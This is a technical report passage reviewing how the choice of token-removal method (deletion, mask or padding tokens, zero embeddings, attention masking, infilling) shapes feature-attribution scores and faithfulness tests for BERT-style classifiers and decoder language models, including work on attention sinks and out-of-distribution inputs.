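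The MExGen paper justifies larger units on the grounds that they take less computation and make the result easier to read. It does not claim that the altered text is more natural. MExGen does keep each altered text closer to the original than LIME does. LIME chooses the number of units to remove uniformly at random between one and all of them, so an average sample loses about half the text, and by default it draws thousands of samples. MExGen's version of LIME removes at most two or three units at once and draws about five or ten samples per unit. In the paper's tests, filling the gaps with plausible words from BERT had no measurable benefit over using an empty string.

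MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP, SHAP's method for long texts, on seven of eight model-dataset pairs. The test removes the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measures how much the output changes. The gap was largest for Llama 3 on question answering, where MExGen's variants scored between 54.9 and 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. On the eighth pair, PartitionSHAP scored slightly higher, at 33.2 against about 32.

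Some of PartitionSHAP's deficit could come from a mismatch in removal methods. The researchers kept its other parameters at the library's defaults, which would mean mask tokens for the summarization model and "..." for Llama, whereas both MExGen and the test drop the text. The mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, because MExGen's version of LIME also beat Captum's LIME on the one pair where both could run, with the same units and the same number of model runs. Captum's default for user-defined units is empty text, so both versions of LIME should have been deleting text.

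### What recent papers do

Papers from 2025 and 2026 show no common removal practice. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) attributes the answers of models that take images and text together as input. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana et al., 2026) explains a classifier's uncertainty about a medical exam answer, measured as the gap between a lower and an upper probability for that answer. The table compares them with three works from earlier in this report.

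| Work | How it removes tokens to compute scores | How it removes tokens to test them |
|---|---|---|
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Drops sentences, phrases or words | The same |
| Lan and colleagues | Removes nothing; reads attention weights | Attention masking |
| Yuan and colleagues | Padding embedding over all image tokens, all text tokens or both | Padding token for words, blur for image regions |
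| Achara and colleagues | Starts from other exam questions, cut or padded to the same length | Zero embedding |
| *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* | Averages over every token in the vocabulary | "Replacement", with no replacement named in the description |

Only the first paper uses the same removal method throughout. The last paper warns against comparing results across perturbations, but it compares LIME, occlusion and ReAgent, all run through Inseq. It notes that their scores depend on parameters the user sets. It describes occlusion as masking or replacing a token and LIME as deleting or masking tokens, so a reader would have to check the code to learn what input the models received.

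Lan and colleagues mask attention to tokens in Llama 3.1 rather than delete them because, they say, deletion would change the positions of the remaining tokens and require retokenizing. They mask up to 20% of the context while the model generates its answer. But if they used the default position numbers in Hugging Face's generation function, masking would also have changed the positions of later tokens, and their stated reason for not deleting tokens would no longer apply.

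In the image study, the padding embedding decides how much of the total score goes to the picture and how much to the words. Yuan and colleagues record the fall in the log-probability of the response when padding covers the image (D_I), the text (D_T) or both (D_B). The image's part is then

φ_I = (D_I + D_B − D_T) / 2

and the formula for the text swaps the roles of D_I and D_T. Suppose the falls are 30, 60 and 80. The image gets 25 and the text gets 55, so the image's share is 31%. If a blurred image did less damage than a padded one, so that D_I were 20 and D_B were 75, the image's share would be 23%. The method then scales all the image scores to match the share.

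This step has only a small effect on their results. Without it, the score on their joint deletion test, where lower is better, rises from 0.187 to 0.200, and the ranking among image tokens doesn't change. The test removes words completely but leaves a blurred version of each image region, a difference the joint scores can't show separately.

Achara and colleagues set the embedding of the top-ranked token to zero and compare the change in the model's uncertainty with the average for 20 randomly chosen tokens. They leave the input length and attention mask unchanged. On 100 questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the uncertainty more than zeroing random tokens did, by 0.038 for SmolLM3 and 0.045 for Llama 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that this shows sensitivity to zeroing, not that the model found the clinically relevant evidence.

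Their other result matters more for anyone trying to reproduce a score. To compare two prompts of different lengths, they had to adjust the reference prompt to the length of the original. In four constructed pairs of prompts, with and without a decisive test result, this adjustment shifted the difference to be explained by between 0.20 and 0.54. In one pair, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when the model read both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 relative to the adjusted reference. The attributions added up almost exactly to the second change, so they passed the usual numerical check even though they explained the wrong difference. Four pairs are too few to establish how common this is, but running the model on the reference before and after adjustment is enough to detect the problem, without computing any attributions.

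### What a reader needs in order to reproduce a score

"We removed each word and measured the change in confidence" could describe most of the procedures in this section. To reproduce a score, a reader needs the following:

- The exact model and tokenizer, and the unit of removal. If the unit is a word, the description should also state whether one occurrence goes or all of them.
- The input that the model received in place of the original, ideally as a printed example with its token numbers. "The library's default" is enough only with the library's version and the model, since the default may depend on both.
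- Whether the altered text was tokenized again, and what happened to the attention mask and the position numbers.
- The output measured, such as the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, and whether the answer stayed fixed or the model wrote a new one.
- For methods that sample, the number of samples, the random seed and how many units went missing at once.
- The same details again for the test, if it removes tokens differently.

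A complete description can be as short as this: "We deleted one token at a time from the token list of Llama 3.1 8B without tokenizing again, numbered the remaining tokens consecutively, and measured the drop in the mean log-probability of the original answer."

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* explains that log-probabilities can shift slightly between runs on the same graphics processor, because the processor may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Two tokens with nearly equal scores may therefore swap places in the ranking on a second run.

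## How unfamiliar are the altered inputs to encoder classifiers?

A score can be exactly reproducible but uninformative, because the altered text may be too unfamiliar for the model's output to mean much. In 2021, Hase and colleagues measured how much the removal method affects this problem in BERT and RoBERTa.

### Five removal methods compared

Developers usually pretrain an encoder classifier to fill in masked words in a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of one task. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 10,000 examples from each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains short texts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The researchers trained ten classifiers for each combination of model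 and dataset. These ten differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

Hase and colleagues then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost. The five removal methods were attention masking, the mask token, deletion, zero embeddings, and infilling, which here meant averaging the classifier's predictions over words that a second language model proposed. Every method removed tokens at the same rates, so they attribute any difference in lost accuracy between methods to how unfamiliar the altered texts were.

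Attention masking and the mask token did best. The table gives the largest lead that the better of the two had over the third-best method at any of the three removal rates.

| Classifier | Largest lead over the third-best method |
|---|---|
| BERT on SNLI | 1.61 points |
| RoBERTa on SNLI | 5.48 points |
| BERT on SST-2 | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa on SST-2 | 4.72 points |

With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings lost up to 10.45 points more than the mask token, and infilling was often more than 10 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for any classifier that has had only ordinary fine-tuning.

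Attention masking and deletion differ only in position numbers, so the gap between them, up to 4.72 points for RoBERTa on SST-2, must come from those numbers. Attention masking produces the more familiar input, even though deletion numbers the remaining words consecutively, as in ordinary text. Perhaps the skipped position numbers help the model. If "not" was the third word of a review and "good" the eleventh, deletion may put them side by side and create the phrase "not good", which the reviewer never wrote. Attention masking keeps them eight places apart.

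Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, give an example of this kind of shift inside the model. In their sentence, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting "is" between them raises the weight to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the unknown token raises it only to 0.08. Some of the increase after deletion is rescaling, but rescaling alone would produce 0.12 only if "is" had held about 42% of the attention from "metric". If it held less, the rest of the increase comes from the two words now being neighbours. One pair of words in one sentence illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

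Mylonas and colleagues conclude that the unknown token is the better replacement. Hase and colleagues didn't include the unknown token, so their comparison can't show whether that token disturbs a classifier more or less than the mask token does.

### What lost accuracy measures

Lost accuracy is only an indirect measure of unfamiliarity. A classifier will make more mistakes on a text with 80% of its tokens missing even if it handles such texts as well as possible, because most of the evidence is gone. This doesn't matter when comparing methods that all leave the same evidence in the text, as attention masking, the mask token and zero embeddings roughly do.

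Infilling adds words, which can change the meaning of the text. Suppose it turns "a gripping, funny film" into "a long, dull film". That is an ordinary sentence, and a good classifier will call it negative. The experiment counts this as an error because the label is still positive. Infilling can therefore lower accuracy even when the altered text is familiar and the classifier reads it correctly. Averaging over many fillings should cancel some of this effect, but having too few fillings doesn't seem to explain the lost accuracy. Hase and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 on part of SNLI, and 10 did slightly better than the rest.

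The procedure also put infilling at a disadvantage. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. Infilling took over ten times as long to run, so they used only one set per text. When 80% of the tokens are removed, a given token has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of remaining in at least one of the ten versions. The vote therefore draws on most of the text, while the single infilled prediction uses only a fifth of it. I would not treat the gap of more than 10 points as evidence of how unfamiliar infilled texts are.

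The vote doesn't favour any one of the other four methods over the other three, but it probably makes all four look more robust than they are in practice, since a leave-one-out score depends on a single altered text.

High removal rates also make the input unfamiliar to the infilling model. BERT learned to fill gaps in texts with about 15% of the tokens hidden, so a text with 50% or 80% hidden is unlike those it was trained on. Kim and colleagues, who proposed this form of infilling for text, stop their test after replacing 20% of the tokens because the replacement words may get worse beyond that.

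Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, replaced every token of a text with the mask token, so that only the length remained. A classifier that coped with such inputs would do at least as well as always guessing the most common label, which needs no evidence from the text. RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this, which missing evidence can't explain.

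Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test that doesn't depend on accuracy. It compares the values inside the model for a new text with those for a set of validation texts and estimates how unusual they are. They masked the tokens that various attribution methods ranked highest and ran the test at each step. Across 16 datasets, the masked texts consistently passed only when the classifier had seen masked texts in fine-tuning. On a few datasets, however, the test flagged fully masked texts as unfamiliar even though the classifiers handled them well, probably because the validation sets contained very few such texts.

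### Has the classifier forgotten the mask token?

Kim and colleagues left out the mask token because they expected it to be unfamiliar to a fine-tuned classifier. Yet the mask token was one of the two best options in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

Both views can be right. The mask token is absent from fine-tuning but common in pretraining, and a classifier keeps much of what it learned in pretraining. A vector of zeros appears in neither stage. Madsen and colleagues found that classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did treat masked texts as unusual, which supports Kim and colleagues' basic point. That is a reason to use the mask token carefully, but it doesn't justify preferring another fixed replacement that may be worse.

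How much a classifier forgets about the mask token may depend on how long it trains. Madsen and colleagues found an exception in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where masked texts passed the test even after ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that the 7,542 training examples were too few for the model to forget the mask token completely. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) studies a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts and whose training objective includes the mask token, so the objection that masked inputs are unfamiliar doesn't apply to it.

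Mylonas and colleagues reject the mask token for almost the opposite reason. Because pretraining teaches the model to replace the mask token with a fitting word, they expect masking to make scores too low. In "a moving and MASK film", for example, the model may fill the gap with another word of praise, so hiding "beautiful" would barely change the output. The low score would correctly measure what "beautiful" adds to the words around it, but it would understate how much the model used the word when it was there.

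Papers from 2026 still use both the best and the worst of the fixed replacements in the 2021 comparison, the mask token and the zero vector. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests explanations by replacing tokens with the mask token. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains a second model to explain a text classifier by multiplying each token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the zero vector. Unlike a special token, this allows a token to be partly present, which the explainer needs in order to learn by gradient descent. For classifiers that average the vectors of all positions, good performance required applying the multipliers a second time. Anyone using this design with BERT would do well to check how accurate the classifier remains when embeddings are set to zero.

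### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument against removing inputs without retraining the model. If a model does worse after the supposedly important inputs are removed, either those inputs were informative or the model is reacting badly to a strange input, and we can't tell which from the drop in performance alone.

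Hooker and colleagues' evidence comes from images. A standard classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant. A new classifier trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original classifier couldn't use it. They propose to remove the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest from the training and test images, train new classifiers, and judge the method by how far accuracy falls.

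They also give an artificial example with 16 inputs, only four of which carry any signal about the label. They rank the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy drops quickly as the useless inputs are removed, so the worst ranking looks like a good one. If the model is retrained, accuracy holds until the removals reach the four informative inputs.

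In this example, all 16 inputs contain a shared source of noise, and a linear model fitted to them will use the 12 signal-free inputs to subtract that noise from the other four. So the original model did depend on the 12 inputs, and the drop in accuracy is a correct finding about that model. The retrained model does well without them because it has learned to subtract the noise differently.

Hase and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because replacing the features is what changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. They conclude that the objection to unfamiliar inputs needs a stronger argument.

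Hase and colleagues rely on a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation socially misaligned if people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. Hase and colleagues suggest that people who read a heatmap expect it to reflect how the model learned from data to treat words as evidence. On an input unlike any in the training data, the output depends more on the random seed, the settings of the training run and the model's built-in tendencies, which they call the model prior. If a score uses that output, these influences end up in the heatmap, where readers would not expect them.

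In their example, two sentiment-dictionary classifiers differ only in their random seed. Both give "great" a 0.98 probability of being positive. When the word is hidden, only a mask token remains, and the first classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive while the second gives it 0.1. The score of "great" is then 0.08 in the first classifier and 0.88 in the second, even though the two agree on every word in the dictionary.

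The output on a lone mask token is also a fact about the model, but a user will never type that input, so the output doesn't help anyone understand what the classifier does with real text. I find this the most convincing part of the argument because it only requires the score to be irrelevant, not wrong.

The argument lacks a measurement. Hase and colleagues trained ten seeds of every classifier but don't report how much the scores of individual words vary between seeds, or whether they vary more for zero embeddings than for attention masking. The dictionary example is also an extreme case, since the altered input contains only the mask token. In a long review with one word hidden, most of the input is still ordinary text, and the seed should matter much less.

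### Confident answers to nonsense

Kim and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to consistently push scores upward. They argue that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so removing any word lowers the probability a little and inflates the scores of unimportant words.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2018, on models that predate BERT. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. On average, this left 2.3 words of questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), 2.3 words of questions about an image, and 1.5 words of the second sentence in SNLI pairs. The models were still about as confident as before. For example, a model correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left of the question, it gave the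 same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Human performance on SQuAD fell from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100 when crowd workers saw the shortened questions. When workers chose between these and questions with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

This is a serious problem for sufficiency. The rationale {did} for the Tesla question has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, so this meaningless rationale scores better than the full question.

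Feng and colleagues also give an example where leave-one-out is accurate. A paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. Removing "Broncos" hardly changes the model's confidence, so leave-one-out gives the word a low score. This score correctly reflects a flaw in the model, which answers without checking which team the question is about. The scores become harder to trust after several removals. In one question about a contest, "advertisement" goes from the most important word to the least important after just one unimportant word is removed.

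Their results also complicate the argument about random seeds. When they gave 150 shortened SNLI inputs produced with one model to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. If arbitrary details of each training run had determined the predictions on nonsensical inputs, the two models should have agreed much less often. More likely, both had learned the same shortcuts from SNLI, in which some words in the second sentence are associated with a particular label. The seed argument applies more strongly to inserted tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, because deletion leaves real words that a model may have learned something about.

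### Training the classifier on altered texts

If altered texts are unfamiliar to a classifier because it wasn't trained on them, they can be added to its training data. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original.

Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label, even though removing "not" from "not a good film" leaves what looks like praise, because the classifier should learn to make the best guess from what is left. If most training texts of the form "MASK a good film" are positive, it should predict that the text is probably positive, leaving some probability for negative in case the hidden word was "not". In effect, "without the word" then means not knowing the word, and an ideal classifier's result would equal the average over possible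 words that Covert and colleagues recommend. Deletion fits this idea less well because the shortened text doesn't show that anything is missing. The classifier then sees "a good film" sometimes as a complete positive review and sometimes as the remains of a negative one.

On SNLI with BERT, Hase and colleagues found that counterfactual training raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also removed almost all the differences between the four methods they tried with it (infilling was too slow to include). The one significant difference they report is that zero embeddings were still 2.23 points behind attention masking with 80% of the tokens gone. With this training, they consider deletion as acceptable as attention masking or the mask token. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

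Madsen and colleagues varied the recipe by masking from 0% to 100% of the tokens in half of each batch and leaving the other half unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When they masked all the texts in each batch, accuracy on ordinary texts fell.

Counterfactual training also changes comprehensiveness and sufficiency, often for the worse. The table shows both measures, in percentage points, for BERT classifiers before and after this training. The rationales come from a random search that tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best value of the measure. All removal uses attention masking.

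| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.1 | 49.0 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
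| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −17.1 | −12.7 | 42.8 | 26.5 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points on BoolQ. Sufficiency got much worse on SNLI and changed little on most of the others. Hase and colleagues explain this by saying that it is easy to find odd fragments that push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 if it wasn't trained on such inputs. On this view, the original comprehensiveness scores partly reflected the classifier's failure on unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of evidence.

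Counterfactual training can also change which attribution method scores better. On SNLI with ordinary training, Anchors, which searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better). After counterfactual training, LIME had the better score (27.1 against 31.0).

Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because a classifier trained to answer from fragments has learned to use whatever evidence remains, and so loses less confidence. Hase and colleagues argue in reply to Hooker and colleagues that a classifier with different training data is a different model. By that argument, the table compares two models and can't separate these explanations. But Hase and colleagues are right that a higher score is no reason to prefer the ordinary classifier if the score partly reflects its behaviour on inputs it can't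 handle.

Counterfactual training has a practical advantage over Hooker's retraining because the classifier trained on altered texts is both the one tested and the one put into use. Counterfactual training can also be used to explain a single prediction, whereas retraining evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset. But it only helps people who can decide how the classifier is trained. For a classifier already in use, it produces a replacement and does not change the existing one's scores.

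Random removal in training also doesn't fully prepare a classifier for fragments that someone has searched for. The best search method in the study could still find fragments of medical articles on which the trained classifier was 20 points more confident than on the full text, about the same as before. Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible on the nonsensical inputs that their own procedure had found. The shortest question that kept the Tesla answer then became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't suffer. Similarly, the models didn't improve when they were fine-tuned on randomly shortened inputs. Hase and colleagues tried training on the fragments that real explanations select, in the last pass through the data only, but this took a lot of computation and the resulting classifiers sometimes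 behaved much like ordinary ones.

Correcting an existing model's outputs takes less compute. Sridhar and colleagues' MCal leaves the model frozen and fits a small linear correction to its class scores, so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the originals more closely. It needs access to those scores, and it applies the same correction to any two altered texts that produce the same scores. Its tests on text used Llama 3.1, a decoder model, so its value for encoder classifiers is still unknown.

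## What changes in models that generate text from left to right?

The encoder studies favour the mask token and attention masking, but that advice does not apply to decoder models. BERT was pretrained on texts with masked tokens, while decoder models learn from complete texts.

### Fillers without a trained meaning

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that decoder models typically have no mask token. GLM, a family of models pretrained to fill in missing parts of a text, is an exception. To train Llama models to fill gaps, they marked the gaps with the padding token and hid it from attention to avoid adding noise.

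Even a trained mask token would give a decoder less information than it gives BERT. In "a moving and MASK film", BERT's vector for the gap can draw on "film", while a decoder's can draw only on "a moving and", because a decoder's positions don't attend to later ones.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a diffusion model with a trained mask token, argues that decoder models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) takes the opposite view. It replaces a word with a mask token designated for each large language model, so that "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a MASK hand", and states that this removes the word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artifacts. The measurements on Gemma described below contradict this assumption for at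 least one decoder, though it is reasonable for BERT.

Padding tokens differ between model families. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) used them as fillers in six small decoder models. Llama 3.2 has a padding token reserved for fine-tuning and Gemma 3 has its own, but Qwen 2.5 uses the same token for padding and for the end of a document. In the middle of a sentence, that token is as out of place as GPT-2's end-of-text token. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid start and end tokens because these can attract a lot of attention, but their filler for Qwen was an end token.

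Their results give an indirect measure of how much a filler disturbs a model. They removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens and combined the drops in the log-probability of the correct next word into one number. When they chose the tokens at random, the model should have lost about the same evidence whatever replaced them, so any difference between two replacements mostly reflects their own effects. The table gives this number for random removal on LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model must predict the last word.

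| Model | Zero embedding | Visible padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A visible padding token did more damage than zero embeddings in every decoder except Gemma 3 4B, and the pattern was the same on a second dataset of German-to-English translations. In BERT, by contrast, zero embeddings did badly.

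In Gemma 3 1B, when the padding token replaced the removed tokens, it made little difference which tokens were removed. Removing the tokens that the best attribution method ranked highest lowered the LAMBADA score by 0.81, compared with 0.63 for random tokens. When zero embeddings replaced them instead, the score fell by 1.67 and 0.42, respectively.

### Attention sinks

The softmax makes every attention head distribute all of its attention, even when no token in the text is useful to that head. Decoder models learn to put the excess attention on a token with little content, usually the first one. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In many models, the first token is a special start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token.

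They also examined one head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there.

A sink changes the effect of removing a word. Suppose the toy head from earlier also attends to a start token with weight 40 and value 0. Its output on "not good film" is then −4 / 50 = −0.08 instead of −0.4. Masking "not" gives 6 / 45 = 0.13, so "not" scores about −0.21, compared with −1.6 without the sink. Removing the start token instead changes the output from −0.08 to −0.4, five times its original size, although the token contributed nothing to the sum.

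Barbero and colleagues observed this damping in Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start token. A leave-one-out score therefore depends on whether the sink is present, even if the sink is unrelated to the word being scored.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how the sink forms. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is never a mixture of different tokens. Within two layers, the model detects this and makes the first position's vector very large, pointing in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. Later heads can then find it easily.

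This explains why removing the start token matters more in some models than in others. Peng and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first position more than 30% of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the start token lowered this share from 94% to 89%, and the share hardly changed from the third layer onwards because the next token became the sink. The model's average loss on ordinary text rose from 2.66 to 2.79. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%, yet the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's training, in which each token attends only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the start token is often outside that window.

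Their texts had at most 64 tokens, so the results may understate the damage in long prompts. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier work in which removing the start token substantially degraded models trained to rely on it.

Removal can affect sinks in several ways:

- Qwen models have no start token, so the first word of a text takes the role. If that word is "Not" in "Not a good film", deleting it also makes "a" the new sink, and the score of "Not" includes the effect of that change.
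- Peng and colleagues cite a finding that stopping any token from attending to earlier positions is enough to make it a sink. A sufficiency test with attention masking could do this to the first token of the rationale if the test hides the start token too.
- Repeating a token can imitate a sink. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), a word repeated many times in Llama 2 draws about as much attention per token as the first token normally does. Replacing half of a text with the same filler creates repetitions too, although the study did not test fillers.
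- The start token makes a poor filler. When Peng and colleagues put eight start tokens in front of a text instead of one, the loss of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 3.22 to 3.92. Eight copies of the first ordinary token, with no start token, raised it by about half as much.

The simplest precaution is to leave the start token and other fixed parts of a prompt unchanged. Yuan and colleagues do this in their deletion test by excluding the chat template's tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

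### How often do altered texts look unlikely to the model?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, directly measured how unfamiliar altered inputs are to a decoder. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2024. One was Google's instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests, which they left unchanged. They fine-tuned the other to classify texts, separately for SST-2, IMDB film reviews and AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories.

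For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used six attribution methods to rank the tokens by how much each favoured the model's answer over the runner-up. They then removed the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% by deleting them, replacing them with the mask token or the unknown token, or masking attention to them. Alternatively, a second language model, the editor, filled the gaps with words that fit a different label. They trained three editors by hiding 5% to 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and having each editor restore the originals.

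They measured unfamiliarity by the negative log-likelihood, which is low if the model predicts a text's tokens well and high if it predicts them poorly. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of this measure over 200 original texts and counted altered texts above it as out-of-distribution, so about 1% of ordinary texts would count too. The table shows the percentage of altered SST-2 texts above the threshold for the instruction-tuned model, averaged over the five removal rates.

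| Removal method | Tokens ranked by gradient norm | Tokens ranked by erasure | Tokens ranked by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Attention masking | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewriting by an editor (range over three editors) | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |

Here gradient norm ranks tokens by the size of the gradient at their embeddings, erasure is leave-one-out with the token zeroed, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. The other three attribution methods gave similar results. On AG-News, 51% to 79% of texts were above the threshold with attention masking, and 86% to 98% with the mask token. These two ways of removing tokens disturbed BERT and RoBERTa least.

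*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations replace tokens to keep the length stable, because deleting them can shift the input away from the training data. In Gemma, however, the two filler tokens made far more texts look unfamiliar than deletion did.

The result of deletion depends heavily on which tokens are deleted. Deleting the tokens chosen by gradient norm left 20% of texts above the threshold, compared with 81% for those chosen by KernelSHAP. A test that compares attribution methods by deleting their top tokens therefore gives the model more familiar inputs for some methods than for others. KernelSHAP's tokens were hardly better than random ones in the study's main test, so 81% may be close to the usual result of deleting scattered words.

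The shares were much lower for the fine-tuned model. On SST-2, nearly all were below 3%, whatever the removal method, and the mask token gave 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0% for the three rankings in the table. On AG-News the shares were somewhat higher, up to 8.8% for deletion.

### What the likelihood test can and cannot show

A high negative log-likelihood means that the model finds the text unlikely, but its answer about the text isn't necessarily wrong or arbitrary. Filler tokens can easily raise the negative log-likelihood without making the answer worse, because the filler itself counts towards the likelihood. For example, a decoder gives the mask token a tiny probability because it was never trained to predict it.

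Suppose a review has 20 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 4, and a text counts as out-of-distribution when its average exceeds 5.5 (invented numbers). If we replace two tokens with the mask token, and the model gives each mask a probability of about two in a billion (a negative log-likelihood of 20), the average rises to (18 × 4 + 2 × 20) / 20 = 5.6. The text then counts as out-of-distribution even if the model predicts every other token as well as before. Shares of 93% to 100% for the two filler tokens are therefore expected, and they are weak evidence of how much the fillers disturb the classification.

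Deletion adds no improbable token, so its 20% to 81% is stronger evidence that the remaining text reads strangely. If the likelihood is summed over the text rather than averaged per token, though, deletion gains an advantage by shortening the text. Attention masking is harder to interpret because the hidden words are still in the sequence, and the result depends on whether the calculation includes the model's predictions for them.

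The test also catches only texts that are too surprising, so it can miss a bland or repetitive text that is very easy to predict but unlike anything in the dataset. An editor that writes fluent sentences will pass even if its edits change the meaning of the rest of the review. The threshold is rough because it depends on the two or three least likely of 200 texts.

The gap between the editors and the other methods is too large for most of these objections to explain. It shows that, for the instruction-tuned model, the editors' texts resemble ordinary text and texts altered in the other ways usually don't.

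### Do the removal methods agree with each other?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the choice of removal method affects which attribution method looks best. For each text, they ranked the attribution methods by the percentage of tokens that had to go before the model changed its answer, with a limit of 50%. They then computed the rank correlation between the rankings from each pair of removal methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and averaged over 200 texts. On SST-2 they found:

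| Removal methods compared | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Two different editors | 0.76–0.79 | 0.74–0.76 |
| An editor and any other method | 0.74–0.83 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Any two of deletion, mask token and unknown token | 0.81–0.94 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Attention masking and one of those three | 0.77–0.84 | 0.43–0.49 |

All the removal methods largely agree in the fine-tuned model, but only the editors still agree closely in the instruction-tuned model. On AG-News, the correlations between attention masking and the three other non-editor methods fell to between 0.25 and 0.27.

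Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think unfamiliar inputs are the likely cause of the disagreement, and conclude that tests on off-the-shelf models should avoid corrupted text. The fine-tuned results give them some support, because in the fine-tuned model the editors agree with deletion about as well as they agree with each other. An editor adds evidence for a different label, whereas deletion only takes evidence away, so one might have expected their rankings to differ for that reason alone.

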